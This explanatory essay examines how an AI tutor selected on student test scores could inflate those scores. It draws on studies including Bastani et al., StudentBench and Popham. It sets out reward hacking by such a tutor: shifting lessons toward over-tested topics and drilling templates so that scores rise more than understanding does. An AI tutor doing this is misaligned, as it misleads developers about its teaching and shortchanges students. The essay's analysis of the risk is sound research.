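# How an AI tutor can raise scores on delayed, unaided far-transfer tests without building understanding

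## What does a delayed, unaided far-transfer test rule out, and what does it leave open?

An AI tutor is a program that teaches by exchanging messages with a student. It explains, sets problems, gives hints and comments on answers. Earlier tutors, such as AutoTutor, were slow and expensive to build because people had to write every explanation and feedback rule by hand. A large language model (LLM), the type of program behind ChatGPT, can tutor after a single written instruction. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that such tutors already reach millions of students.

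Developers can also adjust a tutor using its students' test scores, either by rewarding the model during training when students score well or by comparing several versions and keeping the one with the best scores. An optimizing tutor is an AI tutor whose behaviour is shaped by this kind of selection. The selection keeps whatever behaviour raises scores, whether or not anyone intended it, so the choice of test matters much more than it does for a tutor that nobody is tuning.

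Scores on practice exercises are a poor measure of understanding because the tutor can help with them. A delayed, unaided far-transfer test is given weeks after the teaching, allows no help and uses problems unlike the practised ones. A student who does well on it should understand the subject. That inference is weaker when the tutor was trained or selected to raise scores on the same sort of test, because of how test designers choose their questions.

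### Unaided tests

A student takes an unaided test without the tutor, notes or any other help. This prevents the most direct shortcut, copying the tutor's answers.

The standard evidence that this shortcut matters is a field experiment reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025). It ran in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty classes. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, in which a teacher went over a topic on the board, the pupils worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam with books and laptops closed.

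Only the practice period differed between classes. Some classes had only their textbook and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a plain chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4. The remaining classes had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with longer instructions. Teachers had added the solution to each problem and the mistakes they expected, and the model was instructed to give hints instead of answers.

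On the practice problems, the classes without AI averaged 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT Base raised that by 0.14 (48%) and GPT Tutor by 0.36 (127%). On the exam, the classes without AI averaged 0.32, the GPT Base classes scored 0.05 lower (17%), and the GPT Tutor classes did about as well as those without AI. A school choosing by practice scores would therefore have picked GPT Tutor, which produced no measurable gain on the exam, and would have ranked GPT Base above no AI, even though the GPT Base classes had the lowest exam scores.

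The chat logs help explain the drop. In the GPT Base classes, the most common message was "What is the answer?", and GPT Base answered correctly only about half the time. Bastani and colleagues checked whether its mistakes had misled the pupils and concluded that they were not the main problem. The pupils had relied on the tool instead of thinking for themselves. A questionnaire would not have revealed the drop, because the GPT Base pupils did not believe that they had learned less. The GPT Tutor pupils believed that they had done better on the exam than they would have without the tool.

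This exam was unaided, but it was neither delayed nor a test of far transfer. Pupils took it at the end of the same 90-minute session, and the teachers had written each exam problem to test the same idea as a practice problem. An optimizing tutor could have raised scores by going over the practice problems until the pupils could repeat them.

Students must also actually take the test without help. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) compared answers to two kinds of problem on ALEKS, a mathematics platform whose placement test more than 400 American colleges use. Students can paste word problems into a chatbot, but they have to work on graph problems on screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT came out, the odds of a correct answer on word problems, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% on supervised tests and rose by 85% on unsupervised ones.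 Nobody assigned these students to use or avoid AI, and the 25% estimate is imprecise (the data are consistent with a fall of anywhere from 2% to 44%). Still, it is hard to think of a change in the students or the curriculum that would lower the relative odds on supervised tests and raise them on unsupervised ones. If a developer judged tutors by tests that students took at home, much of the score could reflect help from another chatbot.

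### Delayed tests

A delayed test comes days, weeks or months after teaching ends. This rules out cramming, which is memorizing material just before a test and forgetting it soon after.

A test given right after study can't distinguish what students will retain from what they crammed and will soon forget. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students 25 minutes with an economics text, some with an AI tutor and some without. On a multiple-choice test immediately afterward, the students with the tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher. To keep the test unaided, the experimenters closed the tutor and the text on every screen and dropped two participants who had kept a window open. This design can't show how much of the gain would have remained a week later.

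In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 students at Middlebury College spend up to 35 minutes learning about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and writing an essay on it. A random half could use ChatGPT or any similar tool. Everyone then took a short unaided test, and nearly everyone took another about a week later. In the group without AI, the share of correct answers fell from 56.9% to 50.0% over the week. The AI group's scores also fell, and its lead shrank from 7.2 percentage points to 3.9, or from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.21. The later lead narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068).

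These figures are uncertain and differ between versions of the paper. In another version, Contractor and Reyes report a lead of 6.7 points that falls to 5.1, so about three quarters of it remains after a week, compared with about half in the version that reports 7.2. With samples of this size, the fall in the lead could be noise. The experiment does establish that a week is enough for ordinary students to lose a noticeable part of what they knew on the day, with or without AI.

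The students did not know that the second session would test them again, and none reported studying the topic in between. If they had known, they could have crammed the evening before. This matters for any delayed test, because a delay guards against cramming at the end of the tutoring but not against revision during the interval, which a tutor that stays in touch with its students could schedule.

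### Near and far transfer

A student who has practised a problem often enough may still remember the solution a month later, even on a supervised test. Test designers deal with this by changing the problem, and far-transfer tests change it more than near-transfer tests do.

Near transfer is applying what was learned to a problem that differs little from those practised, for instance only in its numbers or story. The near-transfer questions in *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy* are typical. They described new patients with new complaints, but the right treatment was the same as in the examples the learners had seen. Far transfer is applying what was learned to a problem that differs in several respects, such as subject, setting or form. A pupil who has practised working out sale prices shows near transfer by working out a new one, and far transfer by using a diagram in a biology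 lesson to work out the percentage by which a population has shrunk.

Students can't answer a far-transfer test by repeating what they practised, because no stored answer fits the new problem. *A Special Issue Introduction*, an overview of cognitive psychology in education, gives the usual interpretation that near transfer is evidence of retention and far transfer is evidence that the student has understood a concept.

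How far is far? Psychologists had argued for a century about whether far transfer happens at all when Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, proposed that the two sides were often comparing different things. They described nine dimensions along which transfer can vary. Three concern what the student carries over:

- the kind of skill
- the kind of improvement that the tester looks for, such as speed or accuracy
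- how much the student has to recall without a prompt

The other six concern the distance between the learning and the test:

- the field of knowledge
- the physical place
- the time that has passed
- the purpose of the task, such as schoolwork or daily life
- whether the person works alone or with others
- the modality, for example writing or speaking

In Barnett and Ceci's scheme, delay is one dimension of far transfer. They concluded that the evidence for transfer is substantial under some conditions, but that researchers had not yet tested the critical conditions for many important questions. They also concluded that a single average effect for "far transfer" makes no sense.

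Later usage supports them. In the physiotherapy study, the far-transfer questions kept the same format as the near-transfer ones. *Far transfer of retrieval-practice benefits*, which deals with learning through practice tests, counts a change of format as near transfer and defines far transfer as applying what one learned to new but related information. So calling a test far transfer doesn't specify which dimensions the designer changed and which stayed the same. A student might do well on one such test and badly on another without contradiction.

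Few studies of AI tutors use a test that is delayed, unaided and measures far transfer. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 34 reported any outcome for the learner or the task, and there was even less evidence on transfer or delayed retention.

### Score inflation

A test's few dozen questions are a sample of the target domain, the whole range of knowledge and problems that the score is meant to reflect. The sample can misrepresent that domain even when every answer is the student's own.

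*Teaching to the Test?* (2001), by the education professor James Popham, describes a school district that has a list of 500 words pupils in a certain grade should know and tests them on 25. If the 25 are a representative sample, a pupil who gets 60% of them right knows roughly 60% of the 500. Then a teacher photocopies the test and drills next year's class on its 25 words.

Popham gave no figures for the damage, but a hypothetical example can illustrate it. Suppose a pupil knows 200 of the 500 words, including 10 of the 25 on the test. Both proportions are 40%, so her score before the drill is accurate. The drill teaches her the 15 tested words she did not know. Her score rises to 100%, but she now knows 215 of the 500 words, or 43%.

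If the district drew a new random set of 25 words from the list, her expected score would drop back to 43%. Her actual score would typically vary by about ten percentage points either way, but the chance of a perfect score would be less than one in a billion.

Score inflation is a gain in test scores larger than the gain in the target domain. In this case the score rose by 60 points and the domain knowledge by 3, which leaves 57 points of inflation. The general definition needs one more term. The test distribution is the set of questions that a test could contain, with the probability of each. For a question q, write T(q) for its probability under the test distribution, D(q) for its share of the target domain, and Δ(q) for how much the teaching changed the student's chance of getting it right. The expected gain in score is the sum of T(q) × Δ(q) over all questions, and the gain in the domain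 is the sum of D(q) × Δ(q). Subtracting gives

**score inflation = Σ [T(q) − D(q)] × Δ(q)**

In the vocabulary case, Δ is 1 for the 15 newly learned words and 0 for all the others. For each of the 15, T is 1/25 and D is 1/500, so the sum is 15 × (0.04 − 0.002) = 0.57, the same 57 points.

If the test distribution matches the domain, the bracket in the formula is zero for every question, so no teaching can inflate the expected score. Inflation is also zero if the teaching improves performance equally on all questions, even when the test over-represents some of them. Inflation requires both a test that over-represents some questions and teaching that favours those same questions. It can also be negative, when good teaching favours parts of the domain that the test under-represents.

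Scores can be inflated even when the learning is real. The drilled pupil did learn 15 words. If her teacher had instead picked 15 unknown words at random from the list of 500, the pupil would also have ended up knowing 215 words, but her expected score on the original test would have been 43% rather than 100%. To reach 100% honestly, she would have had to learn all 300 words she didn't know, twenty times as many as the lesson taught her.

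Drill compares less well when problems can be solved by a method, because a pupil who learns the method can solve problems that nobody showed her. Popham's distinction between item-teaching and curriculum-teaching rests on this. In item-teaching, the teacher builds lessons around the actual test questions or close copies of them. In his example of a copy, a question about Gloria, who has 14 pears and eats 3, becomes one about Joe, who has 14 bananas and eats 3. In curriculum-teaching, the teacher aims at the body of knowledge or skill that the questions represent. Both raise scores, but the rise means what a parent or school would take it to mean only when it comes from curriculum-teaching.

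Popham thought that most teachers who drilled test items had never considered what this did to the scores, and he expected the great majority to stop once someone explained it. An optimizing tutor can't be corrected this way. If its behaviour is selected only for raising scores, the selection favours neither teaching the test items nor teaching the curriculum for its own sake, and the tutor tends to end up with whichever takes less effort per point gained.

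Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law. Once people are rewarded for raising a measure, it stops being a reliable guide to what it stood for. The 25 words were a fair guide to all 500 until a teacher had a reason to treat them differently from the other 475.

### Where the three properties stop

A delayed, unaided far-transfer test affects both Δ and T in the formula. Getting a question right now means doing it alone, weeks later, so borrowed answers and crammed facts no longer contribute to Δ. The far-transfer requirement moves T's weight away from the practised problems and their close copies, but none of these conditions makes T equal to D.

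For a vocabulary list, the remedy is to draw new words at random, but far transfer has no list to draw from. Someone has to invent the problems, which must be solvable in the time allowed, suitable for the age group and possible to mark. Designers may return to the same topics and rely on the same few changes to make a problem look unfamiliar, such as a new setting or an extra number that the solution doesn't need. Barnett and Ceci's scheme gives some idea of how much more could vary, since a designer who changes two or three of its nine dimensions leaves the rest fixed.

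Real tests, then, are not random samples of the target domain, and they may differ from it in consistent ways. A tutor that teaches thousands of students and receives their scores can benefit from this pattern without seeing any questions, if lessons that happen to favour the over-represented questions earn slightly better scores and are therefore selected.

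## How can a tutor that never sees the test learn what it will ask?

An exam board can keep its next paper secret until the morning of the exam and still give away a good deal about it. The syllabus is public, and so, usually, are the earlier papers. An AI tutor can draw on four sources of information about a test that it has never seen:

- past papers, which show how often each topic has come up and whether topics rotate from year to year
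- the published specification, which is the exam board's account of what students should know and how the paper is laid out, together with sample papers and examiners' reports
- a pre-test, if the designers built it to match the test that follows
- the scores of earlier students, which show which lessons paid

Teachers have always studied past papers and exam specifications, but few have had the scores of thousands of students alongside a record of the lessons each student received. The developer of an optimizing tutor needs those scores to select the tutor's behaviour.

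### Predicting an exam paper

In *Predicting predictability*, Holmes, Khan and colleagues at Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, measured how much of an exam can be predicted from public documents. They asked teachers to predict the next papers in history, government and politics, and psychology, from two exam boards per subject. The teachers first worked alone and gave a reason for each prediction. Some of them then met and wrote their best guess at the whole paper. After students sat the real papers in summer 2017, subject experts estimated how much of the knowledge and skill each paper required was also required by the predicted version.

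The overlap was generally around 40–50%, and about 60% for one government and politics paper. Some of this overlap would occur without any prediction, because any two papers on the same syllabus share some content. The percentages are therefore not the share of questions that the teachers guessed.

The teachers mostly cited patterns in past papers, the wording of the specification and the structure of the paper. The wording helps because a very detailed specification leaves question setters little room for variety. An earlier Ofqual study, from 2008, found that question setters followed the specification so closely that their questions became formulaic. It also found that a choice of questions could let candidates skip parts of the course at little risk.

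The teachers did slightly better on the specification they did not teach. Teaching a course therefore seems to have added little to what the documents contained, although the groups also had the first round's predictions to work from. A language model can read the same documents, but the experiment did not include one, so it gives no hit rate for AI.

Ireland has publicly debated the same problem. Irish students take the Leaving Certificate at 17 or 18, and it is used almost only to allocate places in higher education. After the education minister called its perceived predictability a national problem, the State Examinations Commission paid for a study by researchers at Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. They examined materials in six subjects, surveyed students and worked in 17 schools. According to the Irish Examiner's *No major concerns over predictability of exams*, they found no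 subject very problematically predictable overall.

The students rated their own predictions more highly, and more than two thirds of those surveyed believed they had predicted the questions well, according to The Irish Times' *Leaving Certificate old fashioned, claims report*. Yet students who studied broadly did better than those who tried to predict topics and left out parts of the course, the news site The Journal reported. This doesn't prove that skipping topics lowers marks, because students who have fallen behind may skip topics for lack of time.

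Some predictability is also useful. A student who has never seen the test's format may fail a question on something she knows, so her score understates her knowledge. For *Predictability in high-stakes examinations*, Elwood, Hopfenbeck and Baird (2015) interviewed 81 Leaving Certificate students in groups. The students saw some predictability in the exams and did not think it was necessarily bad.

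The Irish students were preparing for a single paper, so anyone who skipped a topic that came up lost the marks and had no second chance that summer. An optimizing tutor faces much less risk, because the selection acts on average scores across many students and, usually, several versions of the test. It gains an advantage if its lessons favour topics that come up more often than their importance warrants, even if it can't predict which question will appear next June.

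### Shifting time toward tested topics

Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz (2013), in *The roots of score inflation*, examined the opportunities for teaching to the test in two American states. They distinguish reallocation from coaching. In reallocation, a teacher moves time and effort toward material the test emphasizes and away from material it doesn't. The shift can be between subjects, as when a school cuts history to make room for mathematics, or between topics within one subject. In coaching, the teacher works on details of the test itself, such as a question format that recurs every year.

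Reallocation is harder to object to than coaching. Each lesson can be what Popham called curriculum-teaching, with clear explanations, varied problems and no test questions, and the students do learn the topic. The distortion comes from the choice of topics, so nobody could detect it by watching one lesson.

Reallocation can raise scores only if the test's emphasis is stable enough to exploit. Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, looked for this stability in question-by-question results from the mathematics and reading tests of three US states. NCLB is the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, under which American schools came to rely much more heavily on state tests. Each state has a list of standards for what pupils in a given grade should learn, and each test question belongs to one standard.

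The tests repeatedly emphasized some standards and consistently left others out. A small number of standards usually accounted for a substantial share of the points, so a teacher could have used a few old tests to find out which standards those were.

Jennings and Bearak then found that pupils did better on questions about standards that had made up a larger share of the test in earlier years. They take this as a sign that teachers had aimed their lessons at the standards they expected to see on the test.

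That reading is plausible, but test results don't show what happened in the lessons. Test writers might prefer standards that are easy to write questions for, and those questions might also be easier to answer. The favoured standards might also be the central ones, which a good teacher would spend extra time on even without a test. In that case the extra emphasis would match the target domain, and the higher scores would not be inflated. Researchers have to account for both the difficulty of the questions and the importance of the standards before attributing the difference to reallocation.

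New York State officials concluded that their tests were too predictable. They asked the test's publisher, McGraw-Hill, to cover a broader range of mathematics and reading and to vary the test more from year to year, according to Chalkbeat's *Looking for the culprits behind tests' dropping standards*.

### Four topics out of twenty

A hypothetical course shows how much reallocation can be worth. It has 20 equally important topics, so each makes up 5% of the target domain. On the test, four heavy topics carry half of the points, or 12.5% each, and the other 16 share the rest, at just over 3% each.

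Suppose a student has a 40% chance of answering any question correctly. Teaching her a topic raises that to 90% for questions on that topic and doesn't affect her chances on others. The 90% applies weeks later, when she works alone on problems unlike those she practised, so the lessons produce learning that lasts and transfers. The tutor has time to teach four topics.

If the tutor picks the heavy ones, her expected score rises from 40% to 65%, because the 50-point gain applies to half of the test. Her expected success across the whole course rises from 40% to 50%, because the same gain applies to a fifth of the course. The table compares this with other choices.

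| Topics taught | Gain in score (points) | Gain in domain (points) | Score inflation (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The four heavy topics | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Four at random, on average | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Four light topics | 6.25 | 10 | −3.75 |
| The four heavy topics and four light ones | 31.25 | 20 | 11.25 |
| All 20 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Any four lessons teach the student the same amount, but they can raise the score by either 25 points or 6.25. A developer comparing two tutors by their students' scores alone would rate one four times as effective as the other and couldn't tell that they had taught equally well.

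Inflation is largest when time is short. With eight lessons instead of four, the tutor has to move on to light topics, and inflation falls from 15 points to 11.25. With time for the whole course, the tutor no longer has to choose which topics to teach.

The result also depends on how concentrated the test is. If eight of the 20 topics carried half of the points, teaching four of those eight would raise the score by 12.5 points, of which only 2.5 would be inflation. The result also assumes that all 20 topics are equally important. If the original four heavy topics made up half of what students should know, knowledge of the whole domain would rise by 25 points too.

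The designer can make the problems in this example as unfamiliar as they like by changing the setting or adding steps, but each problem is still about one of the 20 topics. Far-transfer tests therefore don't protect against reallocation unless their designers also spread the questions across the domain.

### StudentBench

A tutor can use past papers to learn what a test has emphasized, and a matched pre-test to learn what the next one will emphasize. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) used a matched pre-test to compare AI and human tutors on the GRE, an American entrance test for graduate school. Handshake AI funded the work and recruited the participants through its own student platform.

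The 2,383 participants were adults with a median age of 21, and each was paid $50 regardless of score. They took a 27-question pre-test on either the Quantitative or the Verbal part of the GRE (86 did both, in separate sessions) and reviewed their mistakes for about five minutes. They then spent an hour on a randomly assigned activity. Most worked with one of 13 AI tutors, some had an expert human tutor on a video call, and a control group watched educational videos unrelated to the GRE. Everyone then took an unaided post-test of the same length.

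Allowing for differences in starting scores, the control group gained 7.8 percentage points and the group with human tutors gained 14.9. The groups taught by the 12 AI tutors that worked in both parts gained between 12.1 and 16.0. Taken together, the AI-tutored groups beat the control group by about 6 points, or between one and a half and two extra correct answers out of 27.

Northcutt and colleagues kept the post-test questions from every tutor, human or AI. The test's writers produced new questions instead of reusing old GRE ones, which might have been in the models' training data. The instructions also forbade the AI tutors to speculate about the post-test. The aim was to prevent reward hacking, in which an AI system raises its measured score in a way its designers did not intend.

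Even so, the pre-test was a detailed guide to the post-test. Expert GRE tutors had matched every pre-test question with a post-test question that had the same subtopic, format and difficulty label. The AI tutors received the complete pre-test record, including each question, the student's answer, the right answer, the time taken and an expert's rating of the difficulty. Students with AI tutors had answered about half of the Quantitative pre-test questions correctly, so a typical record listed about 13 missed Quantitative questions, each with a close counterpart in the post-test.

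The two forms were matched, and half of the students took them in one order and half in the other, so a difference between the forms was unlikely to be mistaken for learning. Any good tutor would also base lessons on a student's mistakes. But if the post-test covers the same subtopics as the pre-test, those lessons automatically favour the tested material, even if the tutor obeys the rule against speculating about the test.

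The instructions told the AI tutor to maximize the student's learning, as measured by a later post-test on "the SAME skills as the pre-test". Because the tutor would never see that test, they said, the only reliable way to raise the score was to "genuinely teach the underlying concepts and methods until they transfer". Another passage said the ultimate goal was to do "everything possible to maximize this student's post-test score", and that ideally the student would genuinely learn too. The tutor was not to tell the student this. The word "ideally" leaves open the possibility of raising the score without genuine learning, which the rest of the prompt rules out.

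The control group is evidence that scores can reliably rise without genuine teaching. Those students had no tutor and spent the hour on unrelated videos, but they still gained 7.8 points, roughly half to two thirds of what each tutored group gained. They had taken a similar test once and reviewed their mistakes for a few minutes. Some may have taught themselves something from those mistakes, and some may simply have got used to the test, but the experiment can't separate the two.

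Even if a tutor has to teach genuinely to do better than the control condition, as a defender of the instructions might still argue, its students' scores could still be inflated. For example, GRE mathematics might consist of 60 equally important subtopics, with the same 27 covered on both forms, and a tutor might have time to teach five of the tested subtopics that a student had missed. If each lesson turned a certain miss into a certain success, her post-test score would rise by 5/27, or 18.5 percentage points, while her mastery of the 60 subtopics would rise by 5/60, or 8.3 points.

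StudentBench does not show that any of this happened. It designed both test forms to match the coverage of real GRE papers, so their subtopics may be a fair sample of the exam. Every post-test question was paired with a pre-test question, so there were no questions on other subtopics, and no audit items, for comparison. The post-test was unaided, but it came immediately after the tutoring and used the same kinds of question as the pre-test, so it measured neither delayed retention nor far transfer.

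### What the scores reveal

The choice of prompts for the StudentBench tutors is a small example of selection by test scores, although nobody trained the tutors themselves on their students' results. Before the main study, Northcutt and colleagues ran a Quantitative pilot of 326 sessions with five combinations of shorter and longer prompts. The longest versions added advice on pacing, scoring and each question format, and more guidance on how to teach. Students gained 14.27 points on average with the shortest prompts and 8.85 with the longest, and this result informed the choice of short prompts for the main study.

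The selection did not favour the most test-specific instructions, and it may not have favoured the best ones. Two of the three AI models had only nine or ten sessions with the shortest prompts, and none of the three showed a statistically significant difference between the shortest and longest prompts. Later groups of students scored higher with the longer prompts, averaging 18.79 points against 15.31 with one newer model and 19.22 against 14.65 with another, but those differences were not significant either, and the groups took part at different times. Even in the main study, with roughly 160 sessions for each AI tutor, a test found no significant difference among the 12 tutors (p = 0.755), so a developer who kept the top scorer would have been choosing largely on noise.

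Averaging over more students reduces the noise. Individual gains in StudentBench had a standard deviation of about 16 points, which we can use to estimate roughly how many students an optimizing tutor would need to find the four heavy topics in the 20-topic course.

Suppose the tutor teaches each of 5,000 students four randomly chosen topics and then sees only each student's total gain. For any two topics, about 840 students will have studied the first but not the second, and about 840 the second but not the first. Teaching a heavy topic adds 6.25 points and teaching a light one adds about 1.6, so if one topic is heavy and the other light, the two groups' average gains should differ by about 4.7 points. Chance would typically shift that difference by only 0.8 points, so the heavy topics would be easy to identify.

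With 500 students, chance would typically shift the difference by 2.5 points. About two of the 64 possible pairs of a heavy topic and a light one would come out in the wrong order, but the tutor would still identify most of the heavy topics.

Real training is messier than this. Lessons on one topic help with others, and a developer who compares whole tutors instead of single lessons learns less from each student. Scores may also vary more after a delay, and doubling their standard deviation would quadruple the number of students needed. But many developers would have marks for each question as well as totals. The tutor would then need far fewer students, because the marks would show how many points each topic carried. Even if the test stayed secret and the instructions forbade any speculation about it, the scores would still steer the lessons toward the topics worth the most points.

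## How far can drilled templates carry a student on problems that look new?

Once a tutor has chosen a topic, it can explain why a method works or drill the method until the student carries it out without thinking. If drill takes less time and earns the same points, selection by test scores will favour drill.

What a drilled student acquires is a template, a fixed problem structure with a fixed solution procedure, into which new numbers or stories go. Take this problem:

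*A printer takes 40 seconds to print 4 pages. How long does it take to print 10 pages?*

A drilled pupil answers it in four steps.

1. **Cue.** She notices two amounts that belong together (40 seconds and 4 pages) and a third whose partner is missing (10 pages).
2. **Classification.** She takes this pattern to mean that the problem is about proportion.
3. **Stored procedure.** She recalls what to do with proportion problems: divide the first amount by its partner, then multiply by the new number.
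4. **Substitution.** She puts in the numbers: 40 ÷ 4 × 10 = 100 seconds.

The procedure works because every page adds the same time and printing nothing takes no time. The pupil can get full marks without knowing this. Her template will serve her well on some new problems and badly on others:

- **Muffins.** *Twelve muffins need 300 g of butter. How much do 30 muffins need?* She calculates 300 ÷ 12 × 30 = 750 g, which is right.
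- **Ten printers.** *Four printers working together take 40 minutes to print a batch of leaflets. How long would 10 printers take?* The cue is the same as before, so she answers 100 minutes. But more printers finish sooner, and the right answer is 16 minutes.
- **Warm-up.** *A printer warms up for the same time before every job and then prints at a steady speed. It takes 40 seconds for 4 pages and 70 seconds for 10. How long does it take for 20?* The template yields 200 seconds if she starts from the 4 pages and 140 if she starts from the 10. A pupil who knows why the procedure works can repair it. Each page still adds the same time, but printing nothing now takes some time too. The 6 extra pages took 30 seconds, or 5 seconds each, so 10 more pages will add 50 seconds to the 70, which makes 120.

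The muffin problem looks least like the original, but it is the only one of these that a pupil can solve with the template. So how unfamiliar a problem looks is a poor guide to whether a drilled pupil can solve it.

A tutor can also drill more templates. A template for shared work would let a pupil solve the ten-printers problem, and one for finding a straight line through two points would let them solve the warm-up problem. Each added template leaves fewer problems that require knowing why the method works, whether or not having enough templates amounts to understanding proportion.

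### How test writers use templates

Test writers use templates too, as when Popham's question about Gloria's pears became one about Joe's bananas. To make a new version of last year's question, they can keep the structure and change the names and numbers. This is quick, and it has a legitimate purpose, because schools can compare scores from different years if the new question is about as hard as the old one.

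In automatic item generation, a computer program makes these changes. A test developer first writes an item model, which is a question with gaps. For the printer problem, it might read "[A machine] takes [a] seconds to make [b] [products]. How long does it take to make [c]?" The developer then lists what can go into each gap and adds rules to exclude silly results, such as half a muffin. With 20 machine-product pairs, 9 speeds and 15 quantity pairs, the program can produce 20 × 9 × 15 = 2,700 different questions.

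No student will memorize 2,700 answers, so the method protects well against leaked questions. But a student can still solve all 2,700 with one drilled template, because they all require the same procedure. Ten item models of this size would give the developer 27,000 questions that required at most ten procedures. The developer could add a model for the ten-printers problem or the warm-up problem, but a person would first have to think of the new structure, which takes far more effort than changing the stories and numbers.

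### Surface features and deep structure

A template's usefulness depends on the cue that prompts a student to apply it. If she has tied the template to a surface feature, one that doesn't affect which solution is right, a small change in how a problem looks can stop her from using a procedure she knows.

In 1988, the education researcher Lorrie Shepard reported that 86% of pupils could add decimals in the vertical layout that their state test used, but 46% could when the decimals were written in a row. In a vertical sum the decimal points are already lined up, so a pupil can add the columns as she would with whole numbers. Given 3.4 + 12.25 in a row, she has to know that tenths go under tenths. If she lines up the last digits instead, she gets 12.59 rather than 15.65.

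Not all of the 40-point gap is due to drill. The horizontal sum has an extra step, so some pupils who had never prepared for the test would also do worse on it. Without figures for such pupils, the gap is better read as a measure of how much the score depended on one layout.

Beginners often rely on surface features, even without test preparation. Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser showed this in 1981 by asking beginners and experts in physics to sort textbook problems into groups. The beginners tended to group problems by the objects in them, such as springs or slopes, while the experts grouped them by the principle that solved them, such as the conservation of energy.

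In *Seeing Deep Structure From the Interactions of Surface Features*, Chi and VanLehn (2012) review how students who have solved one problem do on another with the same underlying structure. Students nearly always succeed when the two problems look alike, largely by copying the procedure, but typically fail when they look different. Chi and VanLehn's main explanation is that students never learned the original problem deeply.

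An experiment by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak used stories in which many weak forces converge on one point from different sides. For example, a general can capture a fortress this way by splitting up his army, and a doctor can destroy a tumour with several rays, each too weak to harm healthy tissue. Participants compared two such stories in writing and then tried to solve a new problem. Of those whose comparison contained the idea of convergence, 91% solved the problem without a hint, against 30% of those who wrote a poor comparison. Gick and Holyoak did not assign people to write good or poor comparisons, so general ability may explain some of the gap.

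How much this limits templates depends on what "deep structure" means. Chi and VanLehn point out that in research on problem solving it often means the solution procedure, so two problems share a deep structure if the same rule solves both. By that definition, the printer and muffin problems have the same deep structure, and a student who has learned to spot proportion under any story has learned to see it, even if she has no idea why the rule works. A test that changes the story but keeps the procedure can identify students who rely on a bad cue, but it can't distinguish those who rely on a good cue from those who understand.

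Long practice at solving problems doesn't necessarily build understanding. Chi and VanLehn cite a study by Kim and Pak of students who had solved about 1,000 mechanics problems on average. The students' skill at solving problems did not correlate with their understanding of concepts such as force and acceleration.

### Remembering a procedure and transferring it

Students can remember a procedure over time without being able to apply it to new problems. Rittle-Johnson, in *Promoting Transfer* (2006), taught 85 children aged 8 to 11 to solve problems such as 4 + 9 + 6 = 4 + _. Children often misread the equals sign as an instruction to add all the numbers, so many write 23 instead of 15.

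Each child solved eight such problems in a session of about 40 minutes and saw the correct answer after each one. An experimenter taught half the children to add the three numbers on the left, then subtract the one on the right. The others had to work out a method themselves. In each half, some children also had to explain, after most problems, how other children had reached one right and one wrong answer and why each was right or wrong. About two weeks later, everyone took a written test with problems like the practised ones, transfer problems in a changed format (such as 8 + _ = 8 + 6 + 4, or a problem with subtraction), and questions about what the equals sign means and how equations work.

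These are the average scores on that delayed test, in per cent:

| How the children learned | Practised kind | Transfer problems | Concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found their own method | 46 | 32 | 38 |
| Found their own method and explained | 64 | 42 | 30 |
| Learned the taught procedure | 60 | 41 | 36 |
| Learned the taught procedure and explained | 75 | 47 | 33 |

Children who were taught the procedure did better on the kind of problem they had practised, and the advantage lasted for two weeks. Teaching the procedure made no statistically detectable difference on the transfer problems, but explaining did. Averaged over the immediate and delayed tests, the children who explained solved 48% of the transfer problems and those who didn't solved 37%, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations.

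The concept scores don't support the idea that explaining improved the children's understanding of equations. Scores in the whole sample rose a little, from 27% on the first test to 34% on the delayed one, and the children who explained gained no more than the rest. In the recordings, children mentioned a reason such as the two sides having to be equal on only 7% of the trials, which may explain why. Rittle-Johnson concludes that explaining helped children to invent procedures and apply them to a wider range of problems.

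So scores on transfer problems rose, and stayed up for two weeks, with no measured gain in understanding. The concept test had only five items and each group had about 20 children, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain. But the test could detect some differences, since children whom Rittle-Johnson had excluded because they could already solve the problems scored 47% on it, against 27% for the participants. The transfer problems were also close to the practised ones, with new formats but the same arithmetic and school subject.

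### Practice in choosing a procedure

A template can fail because the student has forgotten the procedure or because she doesn't recognize when to use it. Ordinary homework mainly trains the procedure. *The Benefit of Interleaved Mathematics Practice Is Not Limited to Superficially Similar Kinds of Problems* (Rohrer, Dedrick and Burgess, 2014) gives the example of a bug that flies 48 metres east and then 14 metres north, where the student must find how far it is from where it started. The solution uses Pythagoras's theorem, but the problem mentions neither a triangle nor a hypotenuse. A student who meets it on a worksheet about Pythagoras doesn't have to recognize that the theorem applies, because she knows the method before she reads the question.

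Psychologists call a worksheet of this kind blocked practice. Interleaved practice mixes the same problems so that consecutive ones need different methods, and the pupil has to choose a method each time. The right choice can depend on a few words. *Spaced and Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (Rohrer and Hartwig, 2023) gives the example of a runner who goes "½ km farther" than another, which calls for addition, or "½ as far", which calls for multiplication.

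An earlier experiment by Taylor and Rohrer, which Rohrer and colleagues describe, shows that pupils given blocked practice could carry out procedures but had trouble picking the right one. Pupils learned several formulas for prisms, such as those for the number of faces and the number of edges. On the test, most of the blocked group's errors came from using the formula for a different kind of problem. When the experimenters then told the pupils which formula to use, both groups scored close to the maximum.

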